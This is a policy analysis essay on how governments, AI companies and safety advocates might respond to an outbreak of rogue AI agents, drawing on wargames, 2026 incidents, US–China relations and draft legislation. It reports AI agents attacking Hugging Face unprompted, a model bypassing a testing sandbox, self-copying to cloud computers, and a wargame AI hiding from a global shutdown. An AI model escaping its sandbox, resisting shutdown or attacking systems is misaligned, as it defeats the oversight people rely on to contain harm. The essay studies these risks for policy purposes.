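| Targeted shutdowns of vulnerable machines and infrastructure | Stop the spread without switching everything off | Containment |
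| Rapid analysis of AI models, perhaps with the labs' help | Identify the source, tell an accident from an attack, find countermeasures | Useful for restraint or a buildup |
| Ways to counterattack | Destroy or isolate the agents | Mostly a buildup |
| Plans to develop and deploy defensive AI quickly | Resist later AI attacks | Buildup |
| Secure communications and backups for finance, food and health care | Keep the country running | Resilience |
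| Options for deterring other states | Stop them from exploiting the crisis | Military deterrence |
| A back channel to China | Coordinate against the agents | Cooperation |

Some of these requests would be hard to meet. The players doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, since it would need to locate the vulnerable machines and get help from their manufacturers, some of which are foreign. An off switch might have to be a physical part of the machine, because the agents could have taken over its software. Ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, a coauthor of the exercise report, has separately raised serious doubts about using those weapons.

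Smith and colleagues report that in every session, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI, and wanted a plan for continuing research and development during a cyberattack. They record no proposal to pause training, license developers or hold back more capable models. This is the most direct evidence available that a security committee facing an outbreak would consider defensive AI before restraint.

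The lack of proposals to limit AI development is weaker evidence than the requests for defensive AI. The players had two hours to handle an emergency, and a pause in training would not have removed any agents from a power plant. RAND's notetakers were also looking for capabilities and plans that the government could develop, and such a list tends to favor things to build. But the players did have chances to propose limits, because the facilitator asked them how to prevent future attacks, and in two sessions they looked back at what the country might have done beforehand. They discussed putting shutdown switches in networked products, but a law requiring those switches would burden the makers of robots and cars without delaying any AI model.

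### When AI development is the subject

Players have proposed something closer to restraint in a different RAND exercise, Two Moonshots. China begins a $200 billion program to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months, then an American company announces that it has already succeeded and asks the government for support. One of the *Infinite Potential* reports (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

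Nobody had died in that scenario, and no AI had escaped. The players discussed restraint because the facilitator had asked them about the race itself. The 26 deaths in Robot Insurgency drew attention to networks and infrastructure instead. In the first weeks of a real outbreak, officials might likewise focus on hospitals and power plants and put off decisions about AI development.

To speed up AI, players often suggested relaxing energy regulations as well as spending money, and they discussed giving labs access to classified data. Those who expected the first country to develop advanced AI to gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

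In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 players. One of the main disputes was whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. But the players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, much as governments put defenses first after COVID-19.

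### Games that let players slow down

Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, lets players affect AI development over a longer period. Teams act as the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Drawing on 43 games over four years, the facilitators found that racing tended to make the simulated world less stable and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development. International agreements came up regularly, but players had trouble making them robust.

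These games support the idea that a crisis could lead to an agreement. They are weaker evidence of how a government would behave in an actual outbreak, because the game was designed around the race and its participants knew they had come to explore it. After a day of watching a simulated race go badly, participants may also be more willing to sign a treaty in the game than a president would be in reality.

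Other exercises draw on AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project about a race to superintelligence. According to one player, a group in Washington that included former officials responded to an obvious AI rebellion by shutting down AI around the world, and still lost. The shutdown took several months. By the end, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had switched off every other AI that might have been able to fight it.

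This result could support either policy. A supporter of a defensive buildup would say that the players shouldn't have switched off their own best defenders. A supporter of restraint would reply that the players should have acted much earlier, before anyone had built a superintelligence that could be hidden. The players also didn't play out their defeat. At the end of the game, most of them agreed that the hidden AI would probably outwit everyone else and regain power. An outbreak of today's agents would be easier to cut off from hardware than the superintelligence in the game.

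Timing made a large difference in two other games from the AI Futures Project. In one, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international pause before any disaster, and the humans won easily. In the other, only China's government was that worried, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, and little to offer an uninterested American government. Even Brazil wouldn't support China's proposal. The game started about nine months before superintelligence, and one person involved thought China could have bargained more boldly.

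In both games, the organizers decided in advance which government would want restraint, so the results can't show whether an outbreak would make a country want a pause. They are about whether a pause would work once a powerful country wanted one.

### European cabinets and American generals

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which officials played larger roles. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila developed them for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, a frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

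The officials found it hard to act against a company their own government had promoted, because doing so meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. This problem would be worse for a government that had launched a national AI project, because it would be investigating itself.

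In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety measures, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer. The officials' proposals for protecting infrastructure included restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks on critical systems. They spent some of their time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis, so they wanted governments to agree beforehand on thresholds for what counts as one. People were directing these attacks, so this wasn't a rogue AI outbreak, but a slowly growing outbreak could cause the same confusion.

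American military exercises tend to begin with the assumption that AI will be part of the defense. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on an Army wargame in which 14 industry executives discussed a hypothetical conflict. One speaker was pleased with AI's ability to detect attacks and wanted agents that could also respond to them. The exercise was a loosely structured seminar and produced no definitive answers. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends using AI in cyber defenses, along with stronger infrastructure and more wargames.

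Simulation designers can also make the cause of a crisis harder to determine. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a simulation in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab. They then saw signs of foreign interference and of a Chinese breakthrough in artificial general intelligence. Real officials might also receive evidence that favors restraint and evidence that favors racing ahead on the same day.

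### What AI companies rehearse

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are preparing for the political reaction that most government exercises leave out. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that they are working through the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI said it runs such exercises to prepare for a range of circumstances and doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

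The companies' planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down, but they expect this to be difficult. Many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on AI construction, and anyone can already download open-weight models. According to Curi, most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can deal with the harm those models might do. So the people with the most to lose from restraint expect politicians to try it, which is some evidence against the impression left by Robot Insurgency. But they also have an interest in taking the threat of restraint seriously and in believing that it would fail.

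The executives are also trying to influence the laws that Congress would turn to after a disaster, mainly by educating its members now. This is sensible from their point of view, since having a plan ready helped after the early cyberattacks.

### How much can a game show?

A game can reveal missing plans even if nobody knows how likely its scenario is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to order a shutdown, and any question that nobody in the room can answer shows a gap in the government's plans.

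The research team tried this approach on several kinds of AI crisis and found that existing institutions seemed less ready for loss of control than for AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological threats. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team assessed had no substitute, so the lack of any one of them could make the whole response fail. These results are tentative. The team had identified 65 capabilities in all, and it supplied the ratings itself, with no more than two for each capability.

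The choice of scenarios can distort planners' list of what a country needs. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once planned around 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and its list of capabilities also skewed toward terrorism. Similarly, an exercise in which every player sits on a security council will probably produce a list of security measures. If RAND had given the same outbreak to players acting as a Senate committee, a product safety agency and an insurance company, they might have talked much more about testing and liability.

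Exercises also can't show how likely restraint or a buildup is. If three of RAND's four groups had called for a pause, that wouldn't mean a pause was 75 percent likely. The groups were small, RAND invited the players, and fictional staff presented them with courses of action that the designers had written and slightly revised between sessions. More sessions would help only if the players and options varied too. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* cites hundreds of simulations, and Rich Girven of RAND has promised reports that combine lessons from different scenarios.

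The players also don't risk losing an election, a donor or a job over their decisions. Robot Insurgency's players discussed the public in only two sessions. They worried about panic and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves, since civilians might also destroy equipment the country needed. They seem to have thought of the public as people to calm or organize. Yet 63 percent of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development in a September 2026 Wall Street Journal poll, cited in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026). After an outbreak, a real president would hear from those voters and from companies heavily invested in the next model.

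## Does it matter whether the model was American or Chinese?

The model's country of origin matters because a government can give orders to its own AI companies, but can only block, punish or bargain with another country's. If the rogue agents came from a domestic lab, the easiest measures would slow domestic developers, but if they came from a rival country's lab, the easiest measures would slow the rival and give domestic developers a reason to hurry.

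### Four possible origins

The table gives the measure each government would probably find easiest. These are guesses based on the powers the two governments have and how they have used them.

| Origin | Easiest for the United States | Easiest for China | Whose AI slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from an American company | Order the company to take its models offline | Keep American AI out of Chinese networks | The American company's |
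| Model from a Chinese company | Tighten chip controls, ban Chinese models | Stop the company, perhaps in secret | Chinese companies' |
| Open-weight model that unknown people altered | Ban Chinese open-weight models | Hunt for whoever altered it | Mostly that of firms that build on open models |
| State cyberweapon that escaped control | Deny it if American, retaliate if Chinese | Deny it if Chinese, retaliate if American | Probably nobody's |

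If copies of an American closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, were spreading, Americans would blame the company that had let the weights out. The US government can act against such a company, as it showed in June 2026 when an export-control directive took two Anthropic models offline. One of them, Mythos 5, later returned in a limited form with added safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Because an order like that slows an American developer, an outbreak of an American closed model is the case most favorable to restraint in the United States. But the order might cover only one company, and its competitors would insist that their own models were safe.

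If the model were American, the Chinese government would blame the company that made it and the American officials who failed to supervise that company. It can't give orders to an American lab, so it would protect its own networks and demand that the United States act. Neither step would slow a Chinese lab, and fear of American AI might bring Chinese labs more funding.

If the agents came from a Chinese company, American officials would probably blame the Chinese government too. They could cut off chip exports and ban Chinese models without delaying any American lab. The Chinese government could stop the company quickly, and it would want to, because rogue agents would threaten stability at home. But admitting responsibility would invite sanctions, so it might act in secret and warn other countries late, as the Soviet government did after Chernobyl. Americans wouldn't know about restraint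 carried out in secret, so it wouldn't persuade them that they could safely slow down.

The third possibility is that somebody downloads an open-weight model, strips out its safety training and lets it loose. The culprit could then be from any country, but politicians would probably blame the developer's country anyway. If the model was Chinese, the United States could ban it. A ban would hurt American start-ups that use such models, while OpenAI and Anthropic would face less cheap competition. The Chinese government would be reluctant to restrict open releases, because Chinese companies use them to win customers abroad.

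The last possibility is a military agent that its operators can no longer call off. The government that built it would know best how to stop it, but would have to reveal a secret weapon to help anyone else. The victims would treat the damage as an attack whether or not anyone had intended it, and would want retaliation and better weapons of their own. Since no private lab would be at fault, the pace of commercial AI would hardly change.

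### What Chinese officials said about the American escapes

The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American companies' models. Chinese state media used the Hugging Face incident mainly to promote Chinese AI. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, emphasized that Hugging Face had turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 when American models wouldn't help. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology institute, told the newspaper that the incident had exposed flaws in America's closed approach to AI. Liu Dian of Fudan University wanted the two countries to monitor and respond to risks together, but nobody in the article proposed slowing AI development.

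In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, an opinion piece in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Wei (2026) similarly argued that closed models aren't inherently safer and that countries must cooperate. This argument suits China, whose companies publish their models' weights. It is also incomplete, because an open-weight model that helps defenders can't be recalled if someone misuses it.

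In September Chinese officials began to describe American AI as a threat. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could put China's critical infrastructure at risk, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chen was concerned about how capable these models were, and he called for stronger security in China.

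By then several American executives had called for a slowdown. The Global Times attacked Anthropic's appeal as a Cold War tactic, even though the American labs were ahead and a slowdown might have helped China. On September 14 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded that spreading stories about the AI threat was in nobody's interest, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Guo was more conciliatory a day later. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported him as saying that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly governments had to improve their measures against loss of control, and that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone.

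Chinese officials may have suspected that a slowdown on American terms would preserve America's lead. At the UN Security Council that month, Pakistan, a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organization, warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) took this as criticism of American chip controls. After an outbreak, even a sincere American proposal to limit training could raise the same suspicion.

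### China's rules on loss of control

Chinese regulators had described something close to a rogue AI outbreak well before any agent attacked Hugging Face. A safety framework released in September 2024, under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator, did not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence could precede such behavior, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

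In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and leave users the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines came two months before the Hugging Face incident, so they weren't a response to it.

A third version of the safety framework followed on September 14. According to the law professor Wen Yuheng, interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), it pays closer attention to agents and recommends stronger management of open-source AI, but it isn't mandatory. Wen still expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

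None of these measures limits how capable a model may be, but they would make restraint easier after an outbreak because officials could turn existing recommendations into requirements. In August 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

China may need such rules as much as the United States does. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. This suggests that improving American labs alone would not prevent an outbreak.

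### How the United States reacted to Chinese models and tools

American officials were already hostile to Moonshot before that test, for other reasons. On July 22 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused the company of stealing from Anthropic's Fable to help build Kimi K3. The government was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, noted the irony that this was happening just after a Chinese model had helped an American start-up investigate OpenAI's agents. Chen and colleagues report that almost 200 technology companies objected, saying a ban would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading.

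In September American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that China's progress came from its own work, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

#### The Artex alert

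The FBI issued an alert on November 13 about Artex, an open-source program that can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that a Chinese security engineer published it in August, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and eventually took it down. By then other people had made copies, variants and a commercial version. According to the FBI, some attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

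Artex resembles an outbreak in one way, since its author can't recall it. But people choose its targets, so the attacks are directed. The FBI's alert, which was meant to help defenders, was also fairly restrained. It warned that both criminals and states were using the tool.

The accusations became more serious in December. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that American officials believe intruders used Artex at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Officials also said that hackers affiliated with China were most likely behind the CIA and FBI breaches, according to *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (PYMNTS, 2026). But *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named no culprit when it published another warning about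 AI-enabled attacks on December 5.

#### The chip rule

A rule that took effect on November 19 slows Chinese developers much more directly. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until then, Chinese labs could rent time abroad on chips they couldn't legally import. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. No American company has agreed to a comparable delay for its own models.

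A day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks was for American labs to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the basic argument for a defensive buildup, and he made it without an outbreak. He would presumably make it more forcefully if a Chinese model had caused one.

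#### An imperfect comparison

After American models escaped, the president asked the companies for a promise. The government responded to problems with Chinese companies and hackers by making accusations, considering a ban and restricting chips. This difference might seem to suggest that the United States would excuse an American accident and punish a Chinese one.

The evidence doesn't quite show this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions, while people used Artex deliberately, and governments usually treat a crime more harshly than an accident. The chip rule extends a policy from 2022 that has military and commercial aims. The complaints about Moonshot concerned theft and competition, and the American government didn't present any of its measures as a response to Kimi K3's behavior in the British test.

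American officials can already slow Chinese labs with export controls on chips, which they keep extending, but they have no mandatory national framework that could slow all American labs. After an outbreak, a government in a hurry would find it easier to extend the chip controls than to get a licensing law through Congress.

### An agreement to send warnings

The two governments have discussed AI risks since the escapes. In September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

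Trump said publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, standing beside him at the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The two leaders agreed at that summit to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan is close to the back channel that the players in RAND's exercise wanted. But public statements didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds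 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the chip rule took effect. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement. The official Chinese account reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks, but doesn't mention that agreement (Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Even if both sides honor the agreement, requiring a person's involvement in starting an operation won't stop a cyberweapon that people launched properly and then lost control of.

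These talks are real cooperation against loss of control, and the escapes probably encouraged them. But the talks don't limit the training or release of any model. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Does fear of China rule out a slowdown?

Many American officials and commentators think the model's origin matters, because they expect China to use any American pause to catch up. Trump gave this reason in September for not wanting new guardrails. This argument against a pause would be most persuasive if the rogue agents had come from China, and less so if they had come from an American lab, because a lead over China doesn't protect Americans from their own companies' mistakes.

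The opposing view is that rogue agents would threaten both governments and wouldn't obey either one, so both would gain by stopping them. Dario Amodei made a version of this argument to the UN Security Council in September. He proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify that countries keep their promises. Sam Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which counts against the claim that the race makes slowing down impossible.

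Verification is the main obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. That might help investigators tell that an army had built an escaped cyberweapon, but it would not slow the training of civilian models.

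Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. This has been accurate so far. The two governments have agreed to warn each other despite fear of losing to China, but neither has accepted a limit on its own labs. An outbreak would make warnings and joint cleanup much more valuable to both, but it would lead to shared limits only if each government also came to believe that its own labs might cause the next one.

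### If nobody can prove where the agents came from

If the model's country of origin is known, that country's government at least has a company to restrain. If the origin is unknown, the American and Chinese governments can each blame the other country's labs and leave their own alone.

A government also needs less proof to act against a rival country. An American lab facing a shutdown order could go to court and demand evidence, while a Chinese lab that loses access to American chips has much less recourse. A president who is unsure where the agents came from might therefore start with chip controls, and could defend them even if the agents turned out to be American.

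Partial evidence could make matters worse. Suppose investigators found that captured agents ran on a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone could have released those agents. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year before the company's spring report, so a criminal in any country might well choose one. Many people would still hear that Chinese AI was attacking American hospitals.

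In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger in the race comes from a long period in which governments are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. Both points apply to an outbreak of unknown origin, because the agents would keep attacking during the investigation and each new blackout could look like deliberate escalation. Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might reduce the uncertainty, but Miles Brundage replies that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. Brundage's warning would matter more after an outbreak, since a faster race could cause another escape before anyone had explained the first.

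The new warning channel could help if officials used it early. But a government might not know in the first days whether one of its own labs was responsible, so an early warning might be wrong. If it waited to be sure, the delay would look like concealment. A denial would persuade few people without evidence, and the best evidence would be a comparison between the captured agents and the lab's own models. The lab would have to give foreign investigators access to weights that it protects as a trade secret and that its government considers a strategic asset.

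Uncertainty about the model's origin could favor restraint, because a government that suspected its own lab would have a reason to hold back new models until it knew more. But it would have an equally strong reason to hide its suspicion, and a rival that saw only denials would have no reason to hold back too.

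## Can safety advocates steer the response toward restraint?

After an outbreak, officials might have to choose a policy before anyone knew where the agents came from, and they would probably choose among plans that already existed. Safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners, legislators and AI company staff who want limits on AI because they fear a disaster, and they have tried to ensure that some of those plans involve restraint. By December 2026, legislators among them had passed safety laws in three states, and the heads of several AI companies had joined them in asking for slower progress. But the advocates hadn't won a binding federal limit on the pace of AI development.

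Federal officials did hold back some models in 2026, for their own reasons. They took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks, and they made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). These decisions affected who could use the models and did little to slow the development of better ones. But they were binding on the companies, unlike most of what advocates have achieved.

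### Laws and emergency plans written in advance

The early cyberattacks mostly helped people who already had a proposal, so it makes sense for advocates to write theirs before an outbreak. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) lays out a three-phase proposal.

In the first phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. In this safety case, the developer argues that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk to the country, for example by helping with a major cyberattack or escaping human control. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. Suppose a company has claimed that its model can't help an amateur attack critical infrastructure, and then finds somebody using it to attack an electricity substation. The company must report this even if the attack fails. Nuclear and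 aviation regulators also require reports of some events that harmed nobody.

In the second phase, the company notifies a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates any emergency containment. In the third, the agency investigates the cause, with access to the company's documents and the model, and can order all relevant developers to improve their safety and security. Ortega points out that American nuclear regulators used similar powers after Three Mile Island, when they stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

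These rules would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because they apply only to models that a company has released to the public. Ortega notes that companies could write cases for their internal models too, and after 2026 that looks essential. The plan also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, since they might have to report against each claim. To counter this, Ortega suggests that the agency review the cases before release. The plan would count as restraint if the agency could reject a weak case or hold back the next model until the developer had fixed a fault. Without such powers, the plan would mostly provide information.

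RAND's emergency plan has a similar limit. In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, Somani and colleagues found that governments had no common way to analyze loss of control, and that the companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for an emergency response. They warned that containment might fail if an AI gained significant resources before anyone noticed. They wanted governments to agree on a definition and warning signs, track computing power, consider mandatory incident reports and protect whistleblowers. They also wanted developers to rehearse escalating an alarm and prepare containment measures they could use quickly.

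All of this would help in an outbreak, but a government could do nearly all of it while speeding up AI development. Neither plan had become federal law by December 2026. The ten practices that federal agencies published in October overlap with parts of the plans, but they are voluntary for companies.

Advocates have done better in the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI safety laws, and a Massachusetts Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. But even the sponsors of the three enacted laws doubt that legislation can keep up. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues called the year's incidents a warning shot and asked the labs to negotiate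 a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification. The labs signed a White House accord later that month, but it did not set a pace for AI development.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

A law written in advance can also make restraint harder. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

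Safety groups compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July with support from both parties. Both bills require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. But under Anthropic's bill the evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price.

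Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found more problems with the bill. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it would not have to consider the harm of not blocking it. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, and it would never let the Commerce Department set its own standards. However, Hashim thought the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act.

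If such a law were in force during an outbreak, the Commerce Department could probably persuade a judge that the escaped model was dangerous. But a policy of restraint would also need to delay another company's next model, and the department would have much more trouble proving that this model posed an imminent risk.

Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk, and export officials had taken two of its models away from every customer. An administration could use the power to block dangerous models to punish a company it dislikes. But Congress could limit this abuse by requiring officials to give written reasons and letting companies appeal quickly, without making the government win a lawsuit before blocking a model.

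Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company would rewrite its draft bill's language on state laws. He described the draft as a translation of the company's earlier policy proposals, and said that some newer ideas about pacing weren't ready to become law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that everyone in Congress would take the draft as what Anthropic was asking for. The main way that preparing laws could backfire is that legislators in a hurry after an outbreak might pass a weak bill because it was ready, and it could then stop states from passing stronger ones.

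### Acting without waiting for an outbreak

Some advocates think it is a mistake to wait for a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, doubt that a clear warning will come, or that people would respond well if it did. They expect AI systems to get a little better at escaping each time, so that each attempt seems familiar until one succeeds. They also think a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive, so any survivable disaster would come from a weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

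Safety advocates compare AI companies unfavorably with NASA. After the Apollo 1 fire, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft could trace the probable causes and redesign it. When a model misbehaves, its developer can't trace the cause in the same way, so it retrains the model until the behavior becomes rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares also draw comparisons with the COVID-19 pandemic and the invasion of Iraq. In August 2025, they complained that the pandemic hadn't led the world to ban the riskiest virus research. The United States banned funding for it 11 months later, so the example now shows a very slow response. The response was faster in the case of Iraq because some American officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence,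 but only if they had prepared beforehand. Supporters of a national AI project could be just as prepared to use the disaster to promote their plan.

The events of 2026 partly match what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. Escapes became news, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing about them, which is more attention than the two expected. But no federal limit followed. Thickstun responded to the Hugging Face attack by saying that the abilities behind it are also useful for defense, which is close to the response they predicted.

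The public reaction to a cyberattack also depends on what people notice. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and it made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers lined up for gas, and the White House got involved. Some people who want AI development halted conclude that a warning will help their cause only if it is sudden and surprising, people blame AI for it, and their anger turns against building AI instead of toward buying AI defenses.

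A rogue AI outbreak would be easier to blame on AI than a pandemic would be. But it might grow slowly, and the escapes of 2026 have already made one less surprising. The last condition is the most doubtful, because people whose hospital is under attack will want defenses.

Acting early avoids this problem, but it requires people to accept limits before they have suffered much harm. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter supporting a moratorium on superintelligence. AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it, but the letter hasn't led to a moratorium.

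### A letter from the AI companies' staff

The 2026 attempts that got the most attention came from inside the industry. On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later reached 1,224.

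The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI development as a whole, but they didn't ask for a slowdown. They wrote that governments, companies and society might need "the option to buy time", that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools didn't exist yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the request, arguing that without groundwork, governments would either fail to coordinate in a crisis or have to coordinate by much worse means.

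Because the letter was limited to a request for tools, it probably attracted supporters who disagreed about whether to slow down. OpenAI itself endorsed the idea that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". But an official could agree with the whole letter and still do nothing for years, and it has not changed any binding decision. It may still be useful, because a pause that nobody can verify won't last, and verification methods take time to build.

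### Amodei's plan

In September, Dario Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's agents could have done catastrophic damage. He urged every lab to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

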